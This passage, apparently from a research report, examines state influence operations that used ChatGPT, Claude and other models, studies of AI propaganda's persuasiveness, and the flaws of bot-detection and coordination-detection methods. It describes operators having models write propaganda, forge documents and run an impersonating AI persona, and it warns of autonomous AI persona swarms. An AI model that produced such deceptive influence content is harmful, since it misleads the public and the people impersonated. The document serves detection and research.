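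OpenAI also supplied details missing from X's account of the Chinese posts about data centres. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the company judged that the operators of one cluster probably worked for a private Chinese technology firm that had provincial governments as clients. The operators used ChatGPT to produce English comments, comic strips, computer code and reports on their own work. OpenAI rated the activity Category One.

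Google and Microsoft have published less about the audiences of individual operations. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, Google's Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported that Iranian groups accounted for about three quarters of influence operators' use of its Gemini model, mostly for research, translation, and writing and adapting messages. In its *Digital Defense Report* (2025), Microsoft counted more than 200 cases of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content in July 2025, over twice as many as a year earlier. The increase may be partly due to Microsoft searching more thoroughly for such cases.

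### State newsrooms and a Gulf network

Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state broadcasters distributed the material. Staff and contractors for Russian state media used Claude to rewrite and translate stories and to write headlines. One employee prepared captions and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts, and at least one of these went on air. Sputnik Africa posted a text on X that matched Claude's output exactly. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output was produced with Claude. RT and Sputnik already had audiences before they used AI, so Claude probably helped mainly by letting one employee do the work of several.

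A user whom Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates had no such audience. The user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, used Claude to write briefings against the Muslim Brotherhood, and published human rights reports under an identity copied from a real Swiss organisation. The user also had Claude write testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council and told it to leave out the UAE. Anthropic is inconsistent about whether the testimony was delivered. In its list of trends, it refers to testimony "delivered" at a live session, but in its account of the case, it calls delivery a goal and says it could not confirm that the testimony reached its audience. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three.

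### Fake journalists and a front think tank

Several operators have used AI to get articles into publications that already have readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that in early 2025 a Chinese operator had ChatGPT write Spanish articles criticising the United States, and mainstream Latin American outlets published them. A year later, OpenAI exposed "Dr Manuel Godsin", a supposed University of Bergen graduate whose photograph was of a law student from St Petersburg. His byline appeared on 53 articles, many of them on African news sites.

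Other operations built institutions, such as the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a group of experts based in Israel and published an index of national sovereignty that was favorable to Russia. Users in Russia had ChatGPT write posts promoting the institute, mostly in English, and told the model to hide any sign of their first language. The model did not write the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles the company checked were copied from elsewhere. The posts typically had few views, although associated Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

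The two operations that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, received higher ratings than this. The Russian operation ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The center employed real researchers under a fictitious leader, Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI's view that the researchers "had no idea" they were working for Russians. They produced most of the center's material themselves.

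The Russians mainly used ChatGPT for internal reports, including on wages, hiring and firing. They also wrote forged "leaked" documents and scripts for fake recordings. In one recording, released during protests in Bolivia, a supposed water company employee warned that the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. The government denied it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that OpenAI rated the operation a 5, the highest score it had given. The company did not attribute it to a Russian agency, though the users showed a strong interest in Politology, a successor to Prigozhin's influence network.

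This case stood out because it led, indirectly, to a political response. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera. That is a real consequence, but it is one politician's reaction. The staff's other claims are unreliable, because OpenAI found that the staff had also taken credit for events they had nothing to do with.

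The Iranian operation, which OpenAI rated a 4, worked mainly through publications and used English as well as Persian. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors. Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies. OpenAI thought a commercial firm might be running the campaign for a client but could not identify the firm or the client.

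Some of these placements were harder to get than others. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in Middle East Monitor, a British outlet. The Daily Kos posts were in a community section where anyone can publish without review. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but Johnson notes that the stories often drew little reaction.

| Operation | What the model did | Audience found | Category |
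|---|---|---|---|
| Rybar, Russia (OpenAI, February 2026) | Posts, batches of comments, sales proposals | From 57 to over 150,000 views per tweet in one batch | 3 |
| Data centres and tariffs, China (OpenAI, June 2026) | Comments, cartoons, work reports | Little or none | 1 |
| Burke Institute, Russia (OpenAI, August 2026) | Promotional posts and replies | Few views; larger Telegram channels | Low 3 |
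| State media staff, Russia (Anthropic, September 2026) | Rewriting, translation, captions, scripts | About 2,000 views for one Telegram post; some broadcast use | None given |
| Fake influencers and testimony, UAE (Anthropic, September 2026) | Briefings, reports, UN testimony | Several platforms; wider attention unconfirmed | 3 |
| Social Research Center, Russia (OpenAI, October 2026) | Internal reports, forged documents, audio scripts | Fact-checks, official denials, a politician's response | 5 |
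| Fake journalists, Iran (OpenAI, October 2026) | Polishing articles, pitches, comments, reports | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |

Linvill, the Clemson researcher who examined X's data-centre accounts, told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut and that it had helped get them caught. He thought the Iranians had gained more, because the model made their English good enough for real publications. That seems right, although anyone willing to pay could already get fluent English. In 2020, a fake news outlet linked to the Internet Research Agency hired freelance writers who didn't know who they were working for.

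### Does AI-written propaganda persuade?

Researchers have tested how well AI-written propaganda persuades people who read it. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert campaigns that journalists or researchers had traced to Russia or Iran. They had GPT-3, a model released in 2020, write new articles making the same claims, and surveyed 8,221 American adults. Among people who read no article, 24.4 per cent agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version. When a person improved the instructions or discarded the weaker articles, GPT-3's propaganda could be as persuasive as the originals.

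GPT-3 is now badly out of date, and newer models probably don't have the small disadvantage it showed. The large effect of both kinds of article calls for more caution, because some of the claims were obscure, such as one that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border, and few readers would have had a settled opinion to overcome. The researchers also asked people for their views right after they had read an article, so the results don't show how long the effect lasted.

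In *Generative Propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. The site had mostly copied articles from other publications with little change. In September 2023, it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a political slant, and traces of the instructions sometimes appeared in the published text. Its output more than doubled and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, Americans found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

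The site's operators may have changed other things, such as their staff or budget, so AI may not explain the whole increase in output. The persuasion result is also modest, because the older articles were largely written by journalists at other outlets. AI seems to have let the site produce more of its own material at the same quality. DCWeekly's best-known story, a false claim that President Zelensky had bought two yachts with American aid, reached a wide audience because politicians and other prominent people repeated it.

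Newer experiments test conversations with AI rather than fixed articles. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Talking to a model changed opinions more than reading a single message from it did. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to pack its replies with facts and evidence, increased persuasion more than tailoring the argument to the person. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The participants were paid volunteers who knew they were talking to an AI, and the study did not use state propaganda. It measured how persuasive a model can be once it has someone's attention.

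### AI-run personas and the problem of reach

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns that operators may soon run large groups of AI personas that remember past conversations, adapt to the people they meet and pursue a shared aim with little supervision. It also warns that thousands of such personas could give a false impression of public agreement. Because each would write differently, investigators could no longer rely on copied wording to find them.

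Some of this is technically possible. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network in which AI agents with a common goal began to promote one another's messages. The other simulated users were also AI agents, so the experiment can't show how people would respond. The Anthropic case closest to the warning involved people linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. They used a shared AI agent with a lasting memory to impersonate a real activist and hold live conversations with his contacts. Anthropic could not establish how much genuine engagement the group's other accounts attracted and rated the operation Category Two.

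Most other evidence suggests that operators have more trouble finding readers than producing text. Anthropic caught a French advertising agency that had used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, with more than 250 accounts to comment on them. The agency was working for paying customers, and Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed it. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response. OpenAI also found that campaigns aimed at established media appeared to reach more people than those relying on fake accounts.

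This doesn't refute Schroeder and colleagues, who warn about the future. Staff at the Internet Research Agency built a big audience for their fake Tennessee Republican account by hand, and AI could make that kind of work cheap. But AI would not stop platforms from removing accounts or make strangers want to follow them, and none of the companies' published cases shows a state using AI personas to build a large following from nothing. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) similarly argues that AI can increase the amount and quality of foreign propaganda, but that its effect on public opinion remains an open question.

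### What the companies miss or leave out

Like the platforms, AI companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it selected notable and novel cases, not typical ones. The reports also quote only parts of the conversations, so outsiders can look up many of the posts but can't check most of the prompts. Companies have reasons to show that their staff catch offenders and that their models refuse the worst requests. Anthropic reported, for example, that Claude would not name real people as militants for a Russian operator in the Central African Republic. The same operator had already used Claude to write employment contracts demanding loyalty to Russia and to recommend which staff to dismiss.

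OpenAI had a more direct interest in its June 2026 report, which concerned campaigns against data centres and the company itself. Some of the accounts had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. OpenAI acknowledged that the campaigns had won little engagement, but called them attacks on "a foundation of US technological leadership". However, it gave its highest rating for impact to an operation that had used its own product, which suggests that it was not concerned only with its image.

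Counts by country are misleading here, as they are for takedowns. Four of the ten cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) probably came from China, though those four included hacking and deceptive approaches to individuals as well as propaganda. None of the nine influence operations Anthropic reported came from China, but Chinese operators may have been using tools other than Anthropic's.

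No company reads the requests when operators download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (Axios, 2025) reports that GoLaxy appears to use generative AI for influence work. GoLaxy could run models this way without leaving any trace at OpenAI or Anthropic. The Chinese user who planned the campaign against Takaichi described colleagues running the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen locally. None of the anti-Takaichi posts that OpenAI found seemed to come from its own models. The company learned that the campaign had gone ahead only because the user came back to have a report polished.

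## Judging whether a single account is a bot

Most researchers cannot see platforms' login records or the prompts stored by AI companies. They can see an account's profile, posts and interactions with other users, and many use software to estimate from these whether the account is a bot. The software checks only for signs of automation, so a high bot score is not evidence that a government runs the account.

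### How a classifier scores an account

The best-known tool is Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University built for Twitter. Several of its makers described it in *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023). It is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort things into categories. The team trained it on thousands of accounts already labelled as bots or humans, and it learned the patterns that best separated the two groups.

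*The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2018) used Botometer to analyse up to 200 of each account's latest tweets and up to 100 tweets that mentioned it. From these the tool calculated more than a thousand features, such as the timing of posts, the kinds of words used, their emotional tone and the account's network of contacts. The most useful features depend on the type of bot. Fake followers tend to follow far more accounts than follow them, while old-fashioned spam bots can be recognised by their adjectives, because they are usually advertising something.

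Early versions of Botometer ran these features through a large set of decision trees, each of which classified the account as a bot or a human. The score was the share of trees that classified it as a bot. Many users misread a score of 0.8 as an 80 per cent chance that the account was a bot. The developers later changed the display to a scale from 0 to 5 and added a separate estimate of that probability.

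Researchers got their training labels by judging accounts by eye, setting up decoy accounts to attract spammers, buying fake followers or collecting self-declared bots. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, pointed out that the largest group of "bots" in the 2019 training data came from a study of spammy accounts from 2009 and 2010, and that study had not claimed the accounts were automated. When Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on one set of labelled accounts and tested them on another, many did badly and a few did worse than chance, a sign that some of the sets contradict each other.

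Researchers must choose a cut-off score to count bots. Many use 0.5, or 2.5 on the newer scale. *Brexit and bots*, a study of Twitter during a British election, set its cut-off so that the top 7 per cent of users would count as bots. It found that other cut-offs changed the number of bots but not how they appeared to behave. This is a reasonable way to study behaviour, but the researchers chose the 7 per cent figure, so it is not a finding about how many users were bots.

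### The base-rate problem

Suppose a classifier catches 95 per cent of bots and wrongly flags 5 per cent of humans. Among 10,000 accounts of which 500 are bots, it flags 475 bots and 475 humans, so half of the flagged accounts are bots. If only 100 of the accounts are bots, it flags 95 bots and 495 humans, so about one flagged account in six is a bot. The classifier's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second there are fewer bots to catch and more humans to flag wrongly.

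| True share of bots | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Chance that a flagged account is a bot | Share of all accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,425 | 425 | 77% | 18.5% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% | 5.9% |
| None | 0 | 500 | 0% | 5% |

The last column matters for claims about how much of a conversation is automated. This classifier would flag 5 per cent of accounts as bots in a conversation that had none. A researcher who knew its error rates could correct for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share and dividing the result by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. If the classifier flags 9.5 per cent of accounts, the true share is (9.5 − 5) ÷ (95 − 5), or 5 per cent. But if the false-alarm rate among these accounts were 9 per cent, the true share would be about 0.6 per cent.

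Researchers can estimate how common bots are by correcting a classifier's count for its error rates on the accounts under study. Gallwitz and Kreil call this way of counting bots circular, because researchers must assume how common bots are before they can use a classifier to flag accounts. That is slightly too strong, since the correction doesn't require knowing the share of bots in advance. However, the tool's published accuracy on its own test data is a poor guide to its error rates on other accounts.

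When Botometer estimates the probability that an account is a bot, it assumes that 15 per cent of accounts are bots. That figure is the top of a range from a 2017 study. As Gallwitz and Kreil note, the study got it by running an earlier version of Botometer, without checking the results by hand.

### Checking the flagged accounts

The simplest test of a bot detector is to run it on accounts known to belong to people. In April 2018, Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer classified 47 per cent of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. In May 2019 the figure was 0.4 per cent, possibly because Botometer's developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the improvement is weak evidence that the tool became more accurate for people outside Congress. That month, it also classified 12 per cent of Nobel laureates and 36 per cent of the staff of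 dpa, a German news agency, as bots, and it missed 61 per cent of the bots in a public collection.

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tracked the bot-detection scores of 4,134 accounts verified as bots or humans for three months. The scores were imprecise, especially for accounts in German, and changed over time. Researchers could therefore count a different number of bots if they collected the scores a few weeks later.

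These tests used accounts already known to be bots or humans. Gallwitz and Kreil also examined accounts that Botometer had flagged among the followers of German political parties. Keller and Klinger had reported that bots made up 9.9 per cent of the parties' followers during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the exercise in May 2019 with the same cut-off and got 51.8 per cent, or 270,572 accounts. The number of bots is unlikely to have grown that much after the election. They then inspected 109 of the flagged accounts, spread evenly through the list, and judged all of them to be false alarms. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, and many others had been inactive for months. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account.

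They did the same with a study of vaccine tweets whose lead researcher, Adam Dunn, had shared his data. Of the 121 flagged accounts they could still examine, 116 showed no sign of automation. Many belonged to doctors and scientists, and at least two were in the data because they had shared a tweet about a sick golden retriever that mentioned vaccinations. The other five were harmless, and one of them was a feed of research jobs.

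This is strong evidence against trusting a bare count of flagged accounts, but weaker evidence for Gallwitz and Kreil's further conclusion that the best guess for the number of bots following the German parties is zero. They did not check the accounts that Botometer had classified as human, and a sample of 109 with no bots is still compatible with a share of 2 or 3 per cent, which would be several thousand accounts. A well-made bot might also have fooled them. They wrote that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious bot posing as a person, but the accounts that US investigators later traced to RT's Meliorator software seem to be examples.

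Yang and colleagues did not answer these findings directly, but they acknowledged that accuracy falls when accounts differ from the training data, use a language other than English or behave in new ways. They tried to reduce the problem in the fourth version of Botometer by training a separate classifier for each type of bot. They advise researchers to label some accounts from their own data by hand if possible, avoid arbitrary cut-offs, and compare the spread of scores in two groups instead of counting bots in one.

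Comparing groups of accounts is better than judging a single one, but it works only if the tool makes the same mistakes in both groups. Botometer might give one group higher scores because more of its members are new to the platform or write in Hindi.

### What the data restrictions have left

Botometer depended on free access to Twitter data, which Twitter ended in 2023. X still sells access, but Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, describe the price as extremely high for researchers. Two of the three also helped build Botometer.

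BotometerLite, a lighter version of Botometer, can score accounts from old data because it needs only the profile information that Twitter attached to every tweet, including the follower numbers at that moment. *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* used it to score accounts as they were when they posted. The full version can't do this because it uses an account's latest activity. BotometerLite is somewhat less accurate because it doesn't consider what the account wrote or which accounts it interacted with.

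For current posts, researchers can also apply for data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which is meant to give them access to platforms' public data and, under certain conditions, internal data. Applications have to concern a specific research project, take a long time and often fail, according to *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* (Holnburger, 2026), published by the German research organisation CeMAS. Researchers can still inspect small numbers of accounts by hand, but they can't easily download a whole conversation and score everyone in it, as researchers did for hundreds of papers before 2023.

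The labels are also becoming outdated. Yang and colleagues warned that operators had begun to use AI to run their bots, which makes detection harder. There is no obvious reason to expect a classifier trained on the clumsy wording of spam from 2010 to recognise a current chatbot's English.

### Pro-Russian posts during the 2022 invasion

Geissler, Bär and colleagues relied on Botometer in *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (2022), one of the largest studies of a suspected state campaign. They collected tweets from February to July 2022 that used any of four hashtags, including #IStandWithPutin. They then removed reports by Western news outlets and posts that used the hashtags to criticise Russia, which left 349,455 messages from 132,131 accounts. About 81 per cent of the messages they had collected were in English, and many came from India, the United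 States, South Africa and Nigeria.

The researchers counted an account as a bot if it scored above 0.5. By that measure, 20.28 per cent of the accounts were bots, compared with 14.25 per cent of those that posted pro-Ukrainian hashtags. The bots wrote about a fifth of the original tweets and made about a quarter of the retweets.

Geissler and colleagues concluded that bots had amplified the messages early in their spread. In their data, bots retweeted other bots unusually quickly, whereas humans and bots retweeted human posts at about the same speed. But humans rarely retweeted bots, so the early push went mainly to posts that few people passed on. The researchers suggested that the bots' real purpose was to get the hashtags into Twitter's list of trending topics, where everyone could see them. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure it. To estimate that the messages reached 14.4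 million users, the researchers counted the followers of everyone who posted them, but many of those followers would never have seen the posts.

The bot share is very uncertain. Botometer returned scores for only 62.5 per cent of the accounts. The researchers attributed the gaps to Twitter's moderation, so the missing accounts may well include the most manipulative ones. The share among all accounts could be anywhere from about 13 per cent, if none of the missing accounts were bots, to about 50 per cent, if all of them were. That range assumes that Botometer classified the scored accounts correctly.

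If it didn't, the figure could be much too high. With the error rates from the example above, 20.28 per cent flagged would mean about 17 per cent were really bots. If the false-alarm rate were 15 per cent, about 7 per cent would be bots, and if it were 20 per cent, hardly any would be. Gallwitz and Kreil found false-alarm rates of this size among several groups of real people, although they used an earlier version of the tool.

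Geissler and colleagues tried to check Botometer's results against a second program, Bot Sentinel, which had enough data to classify 2,661 of the accounts. The two programs flagged similar shares, 25.3 and 26.5 per cent, which the researchers took as support for Botometer's figure. But the programs agreed on only 61.93 per cent of individual accounts, and flagging those shares at random would produce 61.6 per cent agreement. The similar totals are therefore no evidence that Botometer was right. The disagreement does not prove Botometer wrong, since some was to be expected from a program that looks for abusive accounts in general as well as bots.

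Many of the supposed bots had joined Twitter around the day of the invasion, but this looks like weaker evidence of planning than the researchers thought. Botometer uses an account's creation date as one of its features, and Gallwitz and Kreil found that any new account with a single tweet got a score close to the maximum. Someone who joined to argue about the war could easily have looked like a bot.

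The researchers also argued that bots had targeted countries that abstained when the United Nations voted to deplore the invasion, such as India and South Africa. Botometer flagged 24.2 per cent of the pro-Russian accounts in India, but also 23.9 per cent in the United States, which had voted in favour, and only 10.2 per cent in South Africa. It flagged even more of the pro-Ukrainian accounts in India, 28.57 per cent. That figure comes from a subsample and equals exactly two in seven, so it may rest on very few accounts. Still, it suggests that Botometer may simply give Indian users higher scores, whichever side they take.

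A Russian campaign may well have been behind the hashtags. The study shows that a great many accounts posted them, mostly in English, and those posts got fewer likes and retweets on average than pro-Ukrainian ones. It doesn't reliably show how many of the accounts were bots.

### The apps behind the posts

Twitter used to record which app had sent each tweet. Most people posted from the official iPhone or Android app, but operators who ran many accounts often used special software, and its name appeared in the data. Some operators disguised that name. Pote and colleagues found apps called "Twitter for I phone 0" and a fake "Tweetbot for iOS" in which a Greek letter replaced the identical-looking Latin "O".

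One study tested whether information about the apps that accounts use helps to find fake accounts. It used 26 datasets of accounts that Twitter had removed as parts of influence operations, each with a set of ordinary accounts for comparison. The study first ranked the accounts by five other signals, such as shared links and hashtags, and then added the app information. The method is a step towards detecting groups because it links accounts to one another, but it still produces a score for each account.

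The researchers measured success by the AUC, roughly the chance that a randomly chosen operation account ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Adding the apps raised the median from 0.56 to 0.64 and improved the ranking in every dataset except one from Cuba. Even with this gain, the ranking is far too weak to show that a particular account belongs to an operation. One Russian dataset had 20 operation accounts and 25,550 ordinary ones, so almost any list of suspects would consist mainly of ordinary users.

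A shared app is also weaker evidence than a shared phone. Pote and colleagues found Turkish and Russian accounts whose only connection was Hootsuite, a popular commercial tool for scheduling posts. A shared app is stronger evidence if hardly anyone else uses it, but researchers can no longer check this for new posts because X has removed the name of the app from the data it provides.

### The Yandex strikes

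Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. Within a day of the last strike, posts on X claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of Donald Trump, the British party Reform UK and the far-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* reports that six of the most popular posts drew 6.3 million views in total. President Zelensky also promoted the theory, according to *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (DiResta, 2026), and some users said that social media suddenly felt more pleasant.

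The main evidence was a genuine chart from Cloudflare, a company that provides services to websites. It showed "bot" traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4 per cent of its recent peak. Cloudflare uses "bot" for any program that requests web pages automatically. Most of this traffic came from Yandex's crawler, which indexes pages for its search engine and stops when Yandex is offline. As Holnburger explains, the chart does not cover fake users on X or Facebook, which Cloudflare could hardly measure. One popular version put the Reform UK logo beside the chart and claimed that the party's traffic had collapsed, although the chart contained no data about Reform UK.

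Graphika tested the claims against its own records of online political communities. On Sunday 11 October, accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4 per cent fewer than the 42,040 published the Sunday before. Over the previous eleven weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 per cent from one week to the next. The number of active accounts barely changed, from 1,037 to 1,022. None of the communities named in the viral posts had lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters, and the clearest declines were in Russian-speaking communities.

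A Czech member of the European Parliament, Tomáš Zdechovský, had shared a different chart, in which activity around the AfD fell by 30 and then 56 per cent. The French newspaper Le Parisien repeated his claim the next day. The chart had no platform or source listed, so nobody could check it. Graphika, by contrast, gave its dates, totals and the normal range of variation.

Graphika's test rules out the claim that Russian accounts made up so much of these communities that their silence was obvious to everyone. Some Russian accounts could still have stopped posting, because the totals vary enough that twenty bots could have disappeared from a community of a thousand accounts without anyone noticing.

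LetsData, a company that monitors disinformation, came closer to testing that possibility by looking at networks it had already linked to Russia. These networks kept their usual weekly rhythm after the strikes, according to *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes* (Vivdych, 2026). One network that had previously spread fake copies of the German newspaper Die Welt was now promoting a fake version of Ukrinform, Ukraine's national news agency.

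## Detecting coordination among accounts

LetsData could check on Russia-linked networks after the Yandex strikes because it already knew which accounts belonged to them. Identifying a network's accounts differs from spotting bots, because ten people typing by hand in one office may each look like an ordinary user. Researchers who search for coordination therefore compare accounts with each other instead of judging them one at a time.

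### Co-action networks

The usual method starts with *co-actions*, in which two accounts do the same thing to the same item, such as reposting the same post, sharing the same link or using the same hashtag. Researchers connect any two accounts that have enough co-actions, often counting only those that happen close together in time. In the resulting network, two accounts can be connected even if neither has ever followed or replied to the other. A program then searches the network for dense groups, whose members have more or stronger connections with each other than with other accounts.

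*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general version of the method that works with any behaviour accounts share. It applies the method to Twitter in five case studies, including the Hong Kong protests, the Syrian civil war and cryptocurrency manipulation, and identifies groups through shared images, hashtag sequences, retweets and timing. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a strict rule from research on attacks against the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation. The rule linked accounts that had retweeted the same tweet within ten seconds of its appearance. The reasoning behind such rules is that many people may share a link, but strangers are unlikely to repeatedly share the same links within seconds of each other.

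Strangers on social media often don't act independently. Suppose 300 admirers of a politician have switched on notifications for her posts and repost each one within a minute. A method that links accounts by the timing of their reposts would connect nearly all of them, just as it would connect 300 fake accounts run from one office. Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) note in *Setting the clock* that grassroots campaigns and orchestrated manipulation can leave the same patterns.

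Breaking news can also make accounts post in step. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, studied 23 Telegram channels that clustered around Iranian news outlets. In the hours after Iran's missile attack on Israel on 13 April 2024, the channels posted at 13.5 times their normal rate, compared with 3.8 times for other political channels. Over the year, their original posts also fell in the same ten-minute periods more often than their weekly routines would predict. But most of these channels posted in step with similar outside channels almost as often as with each other, which suggests that all of them were following the same events. A group of cryptocurrency advertisers was about equally synchronised, but mainly among its own members. Checking whether a group's members post in step mainly with each other therefore seems a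 useful test for coordination, although it can't show who runs the group.

The time window also affects what researchers find. Panayiotou and colleagues tried windows from ten seconds to one day on 14 operations that platforms had identified. In one Chinese dataset, they found an average of about three groups at a time with the shortest window and 576 with the longest. When short windows detected an operation, the groups consisted almost entirely of its accounts. As the window lengthened, the groups included more ordinary users who had shared the same posts.

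But short windows missed slower operations. They almost never produced a group made up mainly of operation accounts in datasets from Armenia and Venezuela, though they did so more than 80 per cent of the time in one from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. Researchers looking for an unknown operation don't know its pace, so they can't tell in advance which window to use.

Another problem is that the usual clustering programs divide even random networks into groups, as *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) points out. Modularity, a common measure of how well a network divides into groups, can also be high for random networks. A network diagram showing tight, coloured clusters is therefore poor evidence of coordination.

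### Comparing accounts with chance

Researchers need to know how similar two accounts would be if they were not coordinating. A *null model* describes this case statistically and lets them calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as much similarity by chance.

In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) first measure how similar two accounts are in the posts, hashtags or links they share, giving more weight to rare items. The score runs from 0 for accounts with nothing in common to 1 for accounts that share the same items in the same proportions. They then randomly reassign who shared what, keeping each account as active as before and each item about as popular. If the shuffled accounts are often as similar as the real ones, the similarity is no reason for suspicion.

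Two pairs of accounts from a Cuban operation each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair, meaning that chance would usually have made the more active accounts even more alike. Two accounts that each use hashtags 500 times will typically score above 0.9 by chance, compared with about 0.2 for accounts that use them ten times. Any fixed similarity threshold would therefore flag many people just because they post a lot.

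Silva and colleagues tested eight ways of combining this evidence on nine operations. Their best version ranked operation accounts above ordinary ones with an average AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. Its AUC ranged from almost 1 on one Venezuelan operation to 0.34 on an Iranian one, where it usually ranked the ordinary accounts as more suspicious. The tests covered only accounts with enough shared activity to compare, which in the Chinese dataset left out 575 of the operation's 699 accounts.

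### Testing pairs for timing

Silva and colleagues test whether two accounts share too many of the same things. Iannucci and colleagues start from the items two accounts have in common and test whether the accounts acted on them suspiciously close together in time. They examine seven kinds of action, which they call layers: using the same hashtag, sharing the same link, mentioning the same user, replying to the same post, replying to different posts by the same account, reposting the same post, and reposting different posts by the same account.

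For each item that two accounts have in common, one method measures how long after one account acts the other does, and averages these gaps in both directions. This avoids choosing a time window. In each of 100 rounds, the method then redraws the times of the actions at random, and it counts how often the random average gap is at least as short as the real one. If that happens in 4 rounds, the p-value is (4 + 1) ÷ (100 + 1), or about 0.05. A standard formula combines the p-values for all the shared items into one for the pair.

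The result depends heavily on how the researchers redraw the times. Iannucci and colleagues compare four null models:

| Null model | How it redraws the times | Innocent behaviour that can still look coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | Evenly across the period in which anyone in the data took that kind of action | Being active in the same months, keeping the same hours, reacting to the same news |
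| Uniform-account | Evenly across the account's own active period | Keeping the same hours, reacting to the same news |
| Account-activity | On the same date, at hours when the account usually posts | Reacting to the same news |
| Item-virality | From the times when all accounts acted on that item | Keeping the same hours |

The account-activity model would not flag two people who both post during their lunch break, but it would flag two who react at the same time to a celebrity's announcement. The item-virality model is designed to avoid that second error. None of the four models accounts for both posting habits and popularity, and one that did might also miss real coordination.

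Iannucci and colleagues turn each p-value, p, into a score of −ln(p) − 1, where ln is the natural logarithm. Scores average zero for accounts that act independently. A p-value of 0.5 gives a score of about −0.3, and 0.01 gives 3.6. A group's *signal* is the average score of all the pairs in it.

Researchers work out whether anyone could detect a coordinated group, given the signal, the size of the group and the number of accounts in the data. They borrow results from statistics on finding a block of slightly raised numbers in a large table of random ones. Detection can be *impossible* for any method, *easy* for a fast one, or *hard*, meaning that the fast methods they consider fail but a slower one might work. "Detection" means establishing that a coordinated group exists, and naming its members is at least as difficult.

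### Sixty-two accounts among 10,000

Suppose 62 accounts, as many as in the London network, are hidden in a dataset of 10,000. They form 1,891 of the almost 50 million pairs in the dataset. Testing each pair separately would fail, because about 500,000 pairs would have p-values below 0.01 by chance. But all 1,891 pairs involve the same 62 accounts, so weak evidence from each pair can add up.

A group of k accounts among n is impossible to detect if its signal is below √(2 ln(n/k) ÷ (k − 1)) and easy to detect if its signal is above √n ÷ (k − 1). For 62 accounts among 10,000, these limits are about 0.41 and 1.64. A smaller group needs a much stronger signal, and 20 accounts among the same 10,000 would be easy to detect only above about 5.3.

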